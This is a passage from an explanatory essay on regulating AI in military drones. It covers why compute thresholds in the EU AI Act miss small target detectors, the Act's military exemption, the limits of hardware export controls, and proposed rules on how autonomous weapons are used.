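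Forecasts like these have often been premature, and Euromaidan Press describes one case in which enthusiasm collapsed in three months. But boards are now cheap and training data is plentiful. Recent AI seems to have contributed little to the effects measured so far, but its contribution is likely to grow quickly. That growth may come first where it is hardest to see, such as in training detectors or preparing target lists.

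### What this means for regulation

Much AI regulation focuses on the largest models, because they have the broadest abilities. Rules of that kind won't reach the weapons in this history. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose a compact detector needs 10 billion operations to examine one frame, and three times that while it is learning. A hundred passes through Ukraine's five million labelled frames would take

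$$3\times10^{10}\times5\times10^{6}\times100=1.5\times10^{19}$$

operations, or less than two millionths of the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold a thousandfold and still miss the detector, while catching a great many harmless civilian models.

The Act also exempts all military uses. Garcia and Katirai call this a legislative void and note that the law bans some uses of emotion recognition for civilians but leaves armies free to use the same software.

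Controlling the hardware is difficult for a similar reason. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies had made about 57% of the processors, which were mostly ordinary commercial products. The Molniya's designers chose foam, plywood and civilian electronics partly because sanctions can hardly block their supply. Tighter controls might raise Russia's costs and delay deliveries, but they are unlikely to stop a determined army from getting a board that costs a few hundred dollars.

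Rules about use are a better fit. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by who selects the target, so the definition covers both a 1980s radar-homing drone and a 2026 detector. Governments could adopt the Red Cross's recommended limits on targets, area and duration, and require tests that count false alarms as well as hits. These limits would be hard to verify, since a drone's software can change overnight and its wreckage may not show whether a person or the software chose the target.

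Rules for large models still make sense at headquarters, where the models are used. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to extend its definition to any software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. That would close a gap, but it would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab, because as far as anyone has shown, a person approved that target. For systems like Maven, governments also need rules on how old the intelligence may be, who checks it and how much time they have.
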